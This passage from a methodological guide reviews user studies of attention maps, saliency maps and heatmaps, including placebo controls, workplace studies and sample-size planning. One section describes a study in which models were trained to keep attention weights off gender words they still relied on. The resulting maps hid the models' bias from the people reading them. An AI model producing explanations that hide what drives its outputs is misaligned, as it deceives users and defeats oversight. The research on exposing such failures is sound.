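The heatmap of the prominent object is a better placebo than random colours because it looks like a saliency map and usually highlights something sensible, but contains no information about the classifier. The researchers also gave everyone a definition of the label and three randomly chosen photographs of that class before each question, so the people who saw similar photographs had no advantage in knowing what the class looks like.

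| Information shown with the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and EP | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the placebo heatmap. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. People shown Grad-CAM scored only 0.14 points higher than people shown confidence alone. With at least 30 people in each group and scores that varied by about 8 points between people, the margin of error on this difference is roughly 4 points either way, so Grad-CAM could still help or hurt slightly.

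On the dog breeds, only EP and the similar photographs lowered users' accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Users did worse with either of these than with confidence alone or the placebo heatmap. The paper concludes that visual explanations hurt accuracy on the dog breeds, but the 1.15-point drop with Grad-CAM could easily be chance.

These scores also depend heavily on the choice of pictures. The classifier was right on a third of them and wrong on another third. It was also wrong on the rest, which the researchers had changed slightly to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dogs. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations tended to accept more labels, except those with the placebo heatmap, who rejected more. When two thirds of the labels are wrong, accepting more of them lowers a person's score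 even if she is no worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones. The d′ statistic would show how much of the loss came from accepting more labels.

The researchers also analysed the unaltered pictures separately, weighting them to match how often the classifier gets easy and hard cases right in practice. They compared people's accuracy with that of an automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the classifier's confidence passed a fixed threshold. On the unaltered dog pictures, people shown similar photographs did best, at 82.88% against 81.14% for the rule, although similar photographs had lowered accuracy in the full set of dogs. People shown confidence alone or any heatmap did worse than the rule.

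On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the rule scored 80.79%, people with confidence alone 84.79%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.77%. People with any of the three kinds of heatmap, including the placebo that ignored the classifier, beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points, so much of the benefit may have come from seeing the main object highlighted. Without the placebo, the extra 4 points over confidence alone would have looked like evidence that saliency maps help. An automatic rule is also a useful comparison because it needs no participants and shows whether human judgement adds anything.

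Scores calculated without users could not have replaced the comparison groups. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the Grad-CAM and EP maps matched boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The correlation between this match and users' accuracy was at most 0.22, and it was close to zero for EP and for Grad-CAM on dogs. In a small follow-up on ImageNet, six machine learning experts who were shown similar photographs averaged 76.67%, and five who were shown Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.00%. This agrees with the main experiment, but the groups are too small to add much evidence.

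Similar examples also did well in a high-stakes task. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) asked 501 people to judge mushrooms with the help of an AI. Similar photographs improved their decisions more than Grad-CAM maps or explanations based on visual concepts did.

An even simpler alternative is to show people what the model does with many inputs. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 240 people, though without saliency or attention maps. The classifier told apart two kinds of invented animals made of blocks. The two kinds differed in the position of their legs, but the classifier had also learned to use colour and, to a lesser extent, block shape. The researchers confirmed this by changing one attribute at a time, which flipped 41.7% of the labels for leg position, 7.1% for colour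 and 3.9% for block shape.

Sixt and colleagues asked participants which attributes mattered to the classifier. The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured one animal or the other. People did better with this grid than with explanations that grouped pictures by patterns in the network's internal activity. They did about as well with the grid as with altered pictures that showed what would change the output. The altered pictures did, however, help them identify some attributes more accurately. Every condition showed the same number of pictures, so the grid's advantage did not come from showing more of them. A study of the medical classifier could use a similar baseline by listing abstracts in order of the classifier's output.

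Comparing an attention map only with other maps can help a developer choose between them, but it doesn't show whether to use a map at all. Bhan and colleagues found that people sorted film texts about as quickly and accurately with attention maps as with LIME or SHAP. A developer who has already decided to show a map therefore has a reason to prefer attention, because the model computes its attention weights anyway.

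### Attention maps that hide what the model used

A deliberately altered map can test whether people's beliefs about a model follow the map even when it is wrong. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, made such maps from real attention weights by training models to keep attention away from words they still relied on.

The experiment with people used a recurrent network with an attention layer, which read short biographies and labelled each person as a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. The researchers strengthened the link between gender and occupation by keeping only one in ten of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, which encouraged the model to use words such as "Ms" and "he". The model was right 96.4% of the time with these words and 93.3% without them.

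To hide the model's use of gender, the researchers added a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises in training:

Penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention weight on the gender words)

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ if half the attention falls on gender words, and about 0.01λ if only 1% does. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by moving attention elsewhere, while the rest of the training objective still rewards correct labels. This training cut the share of attention on gender words from 50.3% to less than 0.1% without reducing accuracy. The same method worked on BERT, with no loss of accuracy when the penalty applied to the average attention over all heads.

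The model could do this because its recurrent encoder had already passed information about gender to neighbouring words before the attention layer. On a related task, identifying a person's gender, the researchers set the attention on all gender words to zero after training, and a recurrent model still got over 99% of the labels right. A simpler model that couldn't pass information between words instead learned longer vectors for the gender words, which offset their small attention weights.

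Three graduate students then looked at the attention maps of three versions of the classifier, for 50 biographies per version. For each biography, they said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how far the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

| Attention map | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average rating of the map |
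|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66% | 3.00 |
| Model trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |
| Model trained to hide gender | 0% | 2.67 |

The model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to differ from the original usually put nearly all its attention on one uninformative word, and the students did not believe its maps. The model trained to hide its use of gender still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", so its maps were plausible but incorrect. All three models were about 96% accurate and used gender, so the students' answers must have depended on the shading.

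The experiment does not measure how well people understood each prediction, so the 66% is not an accuracy score. The classifier would have got most labels right without the gender words, so gender may not have decided a given biography's label, and nobody checked which labels it did decide. The experiment also had no group without maps. People who saw only the biography and the label might also have had no reason to suspect gender. If so, the hidden maps failed to warn the students but did not give them a new false belief.

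With only three participants, the ratings are very weak evidence. One person rating one point higher would have raised the average from 2.67 to 3.00. The answers about gender are more convincing because the students agreed almost perfectly, but a larger study should repeat the experiment with a question that has a right answer. For example, researchers could ask whether changing "Ms" to "Mr" would change the label, and compare the answers of people shown the original map, the hidden map or no map. If people with the hidden map did worse than people with none, the map would have misled them.

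### Maps of human attention

A map of where people look or what they consider important contains no information about the model. If such a map helps people as much as the model's own map does, the benefit may come from pointing out what matters for the task.

Müller and colleagues compared two kinds of human map with two kinds of saliency map in three experiments. They call all four "attention maps", but none shows a model's attention weights. The human maps came from an earlier study in which 25 people classified photographs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The same people also outlined the areas they found most relevant. The saliency maps came from applying Grad-CAM and XRAI to the same convolutional network. XRAI combines gradient-based scores into connected regions.

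The 60 photographs showed lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. The researchers blacked out all of each photograph except the 5% that was most important according to one of the four maps. In the first experiment, 24 people saw a word such as "desert" for a second and then one of these cut-outs, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. This was sometimes too easy, because even someone who couldn't recognise a dark square as a computer screen could tell that it didn't come from a desert.

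For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 24 new people and made every mismatch pair a category name with a cut-out from a similar category, such as "windmill" with a piece of a lighthouse. In the third, 32 people who had done one of the first two experiments rated from 1 to 10 how well each cut-out showed its category.

| Source of the visible area | Errors on objects | Errors on indoor scenes | Errors on landscapes | Average rating |
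|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 7.9 |
| Human drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 7.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 7.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 6.3 |

In the second experiment, people made significantly fewer errors overall with the human cut-outs (7.7% for gaze and 7.8% for drawings) than with Grad-CAM (12.0%) or XRAI (14.4%). The first experiment gave similar results (6.0% for gaze, 7.1% for drawings, 9.5% for Grad-CAM and 13.2% for XRAI), although Grad-CAM was not significantly worse than the drawings.

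Results differed greatly between types of picture, which the averages don't show. Grad-CAM was as good as the human maps for indoor scenes, where it often showed the dishes on a dining table. For objects, it often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and left the more distinctive top hidden. XRAI did better on objects, but indoors it tended to show features such as windows and chair seats, which could belong to almost any room. The choice of pictures can therefore determine which method looks better, since a study using only lighthouses would have favoured XRAI and one using only offices would have favoured Grad-CAM.

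Müller and colleagues state that their study cannot show whether maps are useful, because it had no condition without them. Participants would have found the whole photograph easier to identify than 5% of it. They also had to identify scenes, not predict what the network would do. If the network recognised lighthouses by their bases, a map of the base would be correct, but people would still struggle to name the object. Each person also saw pieces of the same 60 photographs four times, once for each kind of map, and may have recognised some from earlier rounds. The researchers varied the order, which spreads this effect evenly but does not remove it.

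They also gave the cut-outs to the network. The correct category was among its top five guesses for 80% of objects when the cut-outs were based on human drawings, 50% with XRAI, 35% with gaze and 30% with Grad-CAM. So the network recognised objects more often from the human drawings than from XRAI and Grad-CAM, which are meant to show what it used. This is weak evidence about whether those maps are correct, though, because a picture that is 95% black is very different from the pictures the network was trained on. It could not identify any of the indoor scenes from any of the cut-outs.

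Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, made a similar comparison for text and included the control groups that Müller and colleagues lacked. Participants judged answers that a large version of BERT gave to questions about short passages. The saliency maps came from integrated gradients and a variant of LRP designed for transformers. The human maps came from people who had answered questions about the passages and highlighted the words that supported their answers. These people marked about 15 words on average, so the researchers showed only the 15 strongest words of each saliency map, because the human maps might otherwise have seemed better just for being tidier.

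In the main experiment, 136 other people judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Each person saw either written explanations, one of the three kinds of map, a passage with only the AI's answer highlighted, or a passage with no highlighting. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, so that participants would not favour the human maps because of their source. They explained the deception afterwards.

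| Highlighting | Judgements | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 79.2% |
| AI's answer only | 120 | 71.7% |
| Human map | 128 | 71.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 120 | 80.8% |
| LRP variant | 120 | 72.5% |

People rated the human maps significantly more helpful than either kind of saliency map, by 1.2 points out of 5 for integrated gradients. But they also rated the highlighted answer more helpful than the saliency maps, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the human maps. The participants may simply have liked being shown where the answer was, but without the answer-only group, the researchers could easily have concluded that people value human reasoning.

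The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.28). Each group had only about 15 people, and Pafla and colleagues say their study was too small to detect or rule out small effects. People were most accurate with the integrated gradients maps but gave them some of the lowest ratings, and they spent longer on each answer with these maps than with the human ones. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the less helpful maps made people check the answers more carefully.

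They also warn that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can persuade people to accept it. Across all conditions, participants correctly judged 95% of the right answers but only 52% of the wrong ones. People who trusted the AI more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26).

These correlations do not show that helpful maps caused mistakes, though the warning is reasonable. In nine out of ten errors, people accepted a wrong answer, so anyone inclined to accept what an AI tells them would score low, and would probably also give high ratings, whichever map they saw. The wrong answers in the human-map group also came from people who had misread the passage, not from BERT, and may have been more convincing for that reason. A direct test would attach a more plausible and a less plausible map to the same wrong answer and compare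 how often people accept it with each map.

### A design with four groups

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether attention maps teach people which words the classifier of medical abstracts relies on. Participants study 20 abstracts with their labels and then do a counterfactual simulation with new ones, predicting whether the label will change if a given word is deleted. Half the deletions change it. The maps appear only during training, to prevent leakage. The researcher randomly assigns people to four groups:

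- **No map.** Participants see the abstract, the label and the classifier's confidence, as everyone else does.
- **Displaced map.** The shades are those of the attention map, but on other words of similar length and type. If "placebo" was dark blue, "protein" might be dark blue instead.
- **Attention map.** The shading shows the real attention weights.
- **Ideal map.** The same shades mark the words whose deletion changes the classifier's output the most.

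The three maps highlight the same number of words in equally strong colours, and the researcher describes them all in the same way. This involves some deception, as in Pafla and colleagues' experiment, so the researcher should tell participants the truth at the end.

Suppose the groups score 58%, 55%, 65% and 76%, in the order above. Each pair of groups tests something different.

| Contrast | What it tests | Invented result, in points |
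|---|---|---|
| Displaced map minus no map | Effect of highlighting that says nothing true about the classifier | −3 |
| Attention map minus displaced map | Effect of what the attention map marks, with its appearance held constant | +10 |
| Attention map minus no map | Overall effect of showing the attention map | +7 |
| Ideal map minus no map | Whether a map can help at all with this task and display | +18 |
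| Ideal map minus displaced map | Full effect of marking the right words instead of the wrong ones | +21 |
| Ideal map minus attention map | How much people lose because attention does not mark the best words | +11 |

Users did 10 points better with the real attention map than with a displaced one, but only 7 points better than with no map, and 7 points is the gain a developer can expect from adding the map to a screen. The other 3 points reflect the harm done by the displaced maps. A study without the no-map group would have overstated the benefit.

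If people shown the displaced map had also scored 65%, the attention map would still have raised scores by 7 points over no map, but there would be no sign that its content mattered. Perhaps any shading makes people study the abstracts more closely. If people had scored only 58% even with the ideal map, the researcher should suspect a problem with the task, the training or the display before concluding anything about attention.

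All six contrasts leave open the possibility that attention maps help by marking words, such as "placebo", that any informed reader would pick out. Being reminded of these words could help people learn even if the map agreed with the classifier only by coincidence. To test for this, the researcher can include abstracts in which the classifier relies on something unexpected, such as the publisher's name, and analyse them separately. A map of human attention would not highlight the name, so if people still do better with the attention map than with the displaced map on these abstracts, they have learned something about the classifier that they would not have guessed from the task.

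## Running the test inside a working interface

A study inside a working interface tests an attention map on people doing their own job with their usual software. The researcher can't control everything these people know or see, so the design has to separate the effect of the map from the effects of the text, the predicted label and each user's habits. Epistemonikos, the medical database in which Carvallo et al. tested attention maps, is a useful example because the work there normally includes sorting articles by study design.

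### Fitting an experiment into existing work

The task should be a decision that users already make and that someone else can check. In Epistemonikos, this means labelling an article as a systematic review, a broad synthesis (a wider summary of the evidence), a randomised trial, a non-randomised trial or an article to exclude. The correct labels should come from reviewers who have not seen the classifier's output. Otherwise, the study may count agreement with the classifier as accuracy. If a wrong answer could harm someone, the software can store participants' answers separately from the live records.

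Carvallo et al. used a Chrome extension to add their attention maps to the normal page without changing the underlying system. The page showed the predicted study type with its probability, the abstract, buttons for the user's own label, two rating questions, a tutorial and a progress bar. A separate website might have been easier to build, but users' unfamiliarity with it could have spoiled the results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians who work with AI, found that frequent false alarms and poorly integrated interfaces gave people more to check and disrupted their work. Of the 87 studies in the review that compared people with and without AI, 76 reported positive results, but these comparisons can't isolate the effect of explanations, which the review found to be mixed.

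Everything on the page except the map should stay the same. This is harder than it sounds. Carvallo et al. compared four versions of the abstract:

- plain text with no map
- a coloured background behind each word, darker for larger attention weights
- text that is itself darker for larger weights and paler for smaller ones
- a horizontal bar under each word, longer for larger weights.

Bars need space between the lines, so a long abstract may no longer fit on the screen. Showing words with small weights in pale text also makes them harder to read. A researcher can give all four versions the same line spacing and set a minimum contrast for the palest words. The predicted label should also appear at the same moment in every version. If the label is there from the start, as in normal use, the study measures how well people check it. Asking users for their own label first would show what the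 classifier changed, but would add a step to their work.

The next choice is what to randomise. Suppose four experts each label the same 200 articles. In the schedule below, every expert uses all four displays, and every article appears once in each display.

| Expert | First 50 articles | Second 50 | Third 50 | Last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain text | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
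| 2 | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars | Plain text |
| 3 | Text brightness | Bars | Plain text | Background colour |
| 4 | Bars | Plain text | Background colour | Text brightness |

A difference between displays then can't come from one display having easier articles or more experienced users. Each display also appears once in each quarter of the session, which balances the effects of practice and fatigue. The researcher randomly assigns each expert to a row. The number of experts should be a multiple of four to keep the design balanced.

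This schedule suits questions about the article on screen, such as whether a map helps an expert label it correctly. It is less suited to testing what people learn about the classifier, because an expert who discovers from a map that the classifier relies on the publisher's name will still know this after the map is removed. To test that kind of learning, the researcher should randomly assign each person to one display for the whole study.

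While people work, the software should record the label they choose, whether they change it, how long they take and whether they open the full article. If they can turn the map on and off, the software should record that too. However, comparing articles where people turned the map on with articles where they didn't would be misleading, because they probably turn it on when an article is difficult. A fair test compares articles where the map was available with articles where it wasn't, whether or not anyone turned it on.

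These records don't show whether users understand the classifier, so the study should end with a short counterfactual simulation test on new abstracts without maps. Everyone should take it, including people who never saw a map. Asking the test questions during the work would encourage people to study the maps more closely than usual. Questions about how helpful the maps were should come before the test, since a difficult test could lower the ratings.

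### What a small pilot can find

Experts' time is scarce, so it makes sense to check the interface for faults with a few other people first. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (Xiao and Legrady, 2026) reports a pilot with eight people who had backgrounds in machine learning, visualisation or image generation. The interface displayed real attention weights from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a 2022 model that generates images by turning random noise into a picture, in this study over 30 steps. At each step, the model's attention layers link the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. Participants could see where the attention for "apple" or "table" fell, and how it moved as the picture took shape. The maps combined all layers and heads.

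Participants compared how soon attention settled for "apple" and "red", and said which word dominated towards the end. For a picture of a bird on a branch, they reported how many phases the process had and when the maps for the two objects differed most. Most correctly answered that there were four phases, but the researchers had set that number for every picture and marked the phases on the timeline as named bands. A correct answer therefore shows that a participant could read the display. Testing whether participants understood the model would require a question whose answer was not on the screen, such as how the map for "apple" would change if the prompt no longer mentioned a table.

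The pilot was more useful for finding faults. From one response, the researchers learned that a missing file could make the page load the wrong pair of maps, and they fixed the fault. Participants also asked for clearer names for the phases and a stronger link between the maps and the slider that selects a step. Eight people are enough to find common problems. If a fault affects a quarter of users, the chance that at least one of eight people runs into it is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, but the chance falls to 34% if the fault affects one user in 20.

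Participants' median ratings were at least 4 out of 5 for the timeline, the phase display and help with understanding the process. Without a comparison group, these ratings can't show that the maps improved anyone's understanding. Xiao and Legrady call the results formative evidence, which can guide the design but isn't a test of whether it works. They also warn that people may take the maps as proof of what caused the picture, and they tried to prevent this in their instructions. Researchers could check in a pilot whether such a warning works by asking participants afterwards what the maps do and don't prove.

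### Medical experts rate attention maps

The study in Epistemonikos combined a real task, real attention weights and professional users, which is rare. Carvallo et al. trained three transformers on 399,737 articles and chose XLNet, which had an average F1 of 0.97 on another 18,854 articles. They made the attention maps by averaging the attention weights from XLNet's last layer over all heads.

Five medical experts from different specialties each labelled 200 articles. In the first phase, the researchers chose the displays, and after each article the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the predicted probability and the highlighted words had been. In the second phase, the experts could choose their favourite display or turn the maps off. The paper does not report their choices, which would have been good evidence of whether they wanted the maps at all. It also doesn't explain how the researchers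 assigned displays to articles in the first phase, so some differences between displays may reflect differences between the articles.

The experts did not find the highlighted words very helpful. For systematic reviews, the average rating was 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. For broad syntheses, it was 2.32 with background colour, 2.12 with text brightness and 1.57 with bars. Bars were also rated lowest on both kinds of trial, at 1.62 and 1.63, while the averages reported for the other displays were between 2.03 and 2.34. The predicted probability received average ratings above 4 for every type of article, and the display made no significant difference to those ratings.

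The low ratings for bars were unexpected, because people can compare lengths more precisely than shades. Schuff and colleagues had found that bar charts removed the effect of word length on how important a word seemed. The experts may therefore have liked least the display they read most accurately, and a designer who chose by ratings would miss this.

The experts also completed the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Higher scores mean a greater burden, except in the last column, where they mean the experts thought they had done better.

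| Display | Mental demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

Background colour had the lowest scores for mental demand, time pressure and effort. Plain text caused the least frustration, perhaps because the experts were used to it. With only five people and standard deviations of about 16 to 31 points, the 9-point difference in mental demand between background colour and plain text could easily be due to chance.

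The study shows only that five experts did not find averaged last-layer attention helpful for labelling articles, and disliked it most when it appeared as bars. The large number of articles adds less certainty than it might seem to, because all the ratings came from the same five people. A different layer or a method such as rollout might have produced more helpful maps.

The low ratings may also have had little to do with how well the maps explained the classifier. If the articles resembled the test set, about 3% of the predicted labels would have been wrong, or about six of each expert's 200. Doctors who can recognise a randomised trial don't need a reason for a correct label, but they do need to know which labels to check, and the probability can help them decide.

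The study did not test whether the experts could predict the classifier's labels or say what would change them. It also did not report whether the maps helped them catch the classifier's mistakes, although the extension had collected much of the data needed. Comparing the experts' 1,000 labels with independently checked ones would have shown whether the experts corrected more errors with a map than without one.

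### Air traffic controllers and mental effort

Ratings depend on what people notice about their own experience, so some researchers also record brain activity. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested a heatmap in a realistic simulator with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training.

A genetic algorithm proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. It looked for better solutions by repeatedly selecting, combining and altering candidates. One display showed only the chosen solution. The other added a heatmap of the flight paths the algorithm had explored, with green for changes that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart and red for the rest. Unlike an attention or saliency map, this heatmap showed the alternatives to a decision, which are usually more directly useful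 to a controller than the importance of each input.

Everyone used both displays, in an order that varied between people. A headset recorded electrical activity in the brain while they worked through one scenario with each display, after a warm-up. The researchers calculated workload as:

Workload = theta activity at the front of the head ÷ alpha activity towards the back

Theta and alpha are slow rhythms in the recording. Theta rises with mental effort and alpha falls, so a higher theta-to-alpha ratio indicates more effort. The ratio was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048). Their ratings of the tool's likely effect on their work did not differ significantly (p = 0.620).

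Participants were less positive about the heatmap in the interviews. Students generally preferred it, but experts ultimately favoured the plain solution and worried that the heatmap could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought it would be more useful for training and planning than for live control. From the questionnaire alone, both groups would have seemed to welcome the heatmap, since its effect on willingness did not differ significantly between them.

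Cartocci and colleagues suggest that tools of this kind could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they acknowledge that they did not measure speed, accuracy or errors. Lower effort could mean that the heatmap made the solution easier to understand, or that the controllers checked it less. The researchers could have found out by asking controllers the counterfactual questions that they had designed the heatmap to answer, such as whether a particular aircraft could turn left when the algorithm suggested turning right. These questions have right answers, and asking them about new traffic, after removing the heatmap, would have tested whether controllers had learned how the algorithm chooses a solution.

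### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

The strongest evidence that heatmaps can help people at work comes from two preregistered experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Neither used attention maps. In both, the researchers randomly assigned people to see an AI's score from 0 to 100, either alone or with a heatmap. They told everyone that a score below 90 suggested a problem and that the AI could make mistakes.

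In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They used an interface modelled on their normal one, which showed a picture of a faultless board for reference. The AI compared each photograph with pictures of faultless boards using a standard measure of image similarity. Its score reflected the overall similarity, and its heatmap coloured the places that differed most.

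In the second, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. The score came from a convolutional network trained before the study, and the heatmaps were Grad-CAM saliency maps. This setting was less realistic because the radiologists worked in an online survey with a zoom function rather than in hospital software.

| Result | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
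|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on images with a problem and on images without one. It rose by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 in radiology (1.1 to 8.3). Truss and colleagues' participants read about the factory result in the text on circuit boards. Unlike the fraud analysts, people did not take longer when they had explanations.

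The radiologists' balanced accuracy improved with the heatmaps because they raised fewer false alarms, not because they found more lesions. The figures imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of the lesion-free X-rays when they had heatmaps, and 68% when they had only the score.

With heatmaps, the factory workers also became much better at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, while the radiologists mainly became more inclined to agree with it. I calculated d′ from the average rates, counting each followed prediction as one the participant judged to be right. It rose from 2.6 without heatmaps to 4.1 with them for factory workers, and from 0.8 to 0.9 for radiologists. This comparison is rough because the AI was wrong on only five images in each experiment, as the confusion matrices published by Senoner and colleagues show.

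The difference makes sense given what each map showed. The factory heatmap marked places where a board looked unusual, which was what the workers were looking for. They could compare each marked place with the reference picture and see whether a part was missing or there was only dust. A radiologist who sees a Grad-CAM map still has to decide whether the highlighted shadow is a lesion.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) found a smaller benefit in a randomised study of clinicians diagnosing patients from case descriptions. According to Senoner and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over the AI's predictions alone. Participants had seen explanations from systematically biased models, and Senoner and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced their trust in the AI and therefore the benefit. The benefit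 may also have been smaller because highlighting part of an image helps less with a diagnosis than with finding a fault, since several diseases can affect the same area.

A study tests understanding better if it includes biased models. If a heatmap shows that a model relies on something irrelevant, clinicians who understand the map should follow that model less often than clinicians who see only its prediction, but they should not become more suspicious of an accurate model. The study should report the effect of the maps separately for accurate and biased models, because an average over both could hide it.

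### Better decisions without better understanding

Heatmaps may have helped the factory workers simply by showing them which spots to compare with a faultless board. Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help because experts could check the AI's explanation against their own knowledge. But when they repeated the inspection task online with non-experts, who had little specialist knowledge but could still compare a highlighted spot with a faultless board, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the workers.

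Following the AI more often would also have improved decisions. In the factory, the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, 7.0 points higher than workers who saw only its score. Those workers would have achieved most of the 7.7-point gain from heatmaps by accepting every prediction. The heatmaps must have done more than increase agreement, since workers who had them also overruled more of the AI's mistakes. In radiology, the AI alone scored 82.2%, so accepting every prediction would have raised the score-only group's accuracy by 3.1 points, about two thirds of the gain from heatmaps.

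Questionnaire ratings can miss a real benefit. Factory workers with heatmaps performed much better than those without, but the two groups found the AI about equally useful for their job, at 5.23 with heatmaps and 5.27 without. Workers with heatmaps gave the AI an average of 5.04 out of 7 for providing clear explanations, while workers who had seen no explanation at all gave it 4.59, a difference that could be chance in groups of 26 and 22. The low ratings in Epistemonikos therefore do not prove that attention maps were useless there.

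Neither experiment asked participants to predict the AI's score, though the factory AI would have been easy to ask about because its rule is known. Any visible difference from a faultless board, even a harmless one, can lower the score. Someone who understands this will expect dust or unusual lighting to cause false alarms. The table shows how extra questions and comparison groups could separate the possible reasons for the workers' better decisions.

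| Possible reason | What to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows people where to look | A group that sees the score and a plain circle around the same place, described only as a place to check | The circle helps as much as the heatmap |
| The map persuades people to follow the AI | More boards on which the AI is wrong | People with heatmaps follow both right and wrong predictions more often |
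| Any highlighting makes people more careful | A group that sees the same colours in the wrong place | People also make better decisions with the displaced map |
| People understand what affects the score | A final test on new boards without scores or maps, asking whether the AI would score each below 90 | People who had heatmaps predict the scores more accurately |

More than one reason may apply, so it is best to include several of these additions in one study. As in any forward simulation, the final test needs items on which the AI is wrong, since a good inspector can predict its correct scores just by looking for defects. The researcher can photograph defect-free boards that are dusty or dimly lit, run the AI on the pictures, and keep those it wrongly flags, along with others it correctly passes.

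The same approach works for the classifier of medical abstracts. If doctors label articles more accurately with an attention map, the map may have helped them find the sentence that describes the study's design. To test whether they have also learned about the classifier, the researcher can remove the maps and ask them to predict its labels, including for abstracts it gets wrong. For example, the classifier might label a review as a randomised trial because the review often mentions random assignment. Doctors who predict that mistake, and who also recognise the reviews that the classifier labels correctly, have learned something about how it decides.

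An attention map can be worth keeping even if it improves decisions only by showing people where to look. But if new lighting in a factory caused the AI to raise false alarms, the factory could not assume that its inspectors would recognise them as mistakes. It would need to test the inspectors on pictures taken under the new lights before relying on them to overrule the AI.

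## Planning enough participants and trials to detect an effect

A study with the right measure, comparison groups and interface can still be inconclusive because it is too small. Suppose a researcher asks doctors to predict the medical-abstract classifier's labels, and their scores have a standard deviation (SD, roughly the typical distance from the average) of 15 percentage points. Even if the attention map made no difference, the average scores of 20 doctors with the map and 20 without it would differ by at least 5 points in about 29% of such studies.

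The effect size is how much the map changes the outcome, such as a 5-point change in score. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation (SD) of people's scores and call the result Cohen's d. With an SD of 15 points, a 5-point change gives a d of 0.33. The significance level is the chance of declaring an effect when there is none, and most researchers accept 5%. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists, and a common target is 80%. The smallest effect of interest is the smallest one that would change somebody's decision, such as whether to keep the map.

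For two groups of n people each, the following formula connects these quantities:

Detectable difference = (z_alpha + z_beta) × SD × √(2/n)

The term SD × √(2/n) is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two group averages would vary across repeated studies. To count as significant, the difference must reach z_alpha standard errors. At the 5% level, z_alpha is 1.645 in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction only, and 1.960 in a two-tailed test. If the true effect were exactly that large, half the studies would fall short by chance. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, points out that a study with a result at p = 0.05 therefore has only a 50% chance of a successful replication, not 95%. Adding z_beta to z_alpha makes the planned study large enough that fewer results fall short,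 with z_beta set to 0.842 for 80% power or 1.282 for 90%.

Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. In the doctors' study, a two-tailed test with 80% power needs 142 people per group to detect an effect of 5 points, and about 565 per group to detect one of 2.5 points.

### How a careful plan fell short

The experiment with curves and hidden peaks, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, shows how much depends on the SD. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues assumed that people's accuracy would be spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.95. Such a spread has an SD of 0.60 ÷ √12, or 0.173. With 50 people per group and a one-tailed test, the plan was:

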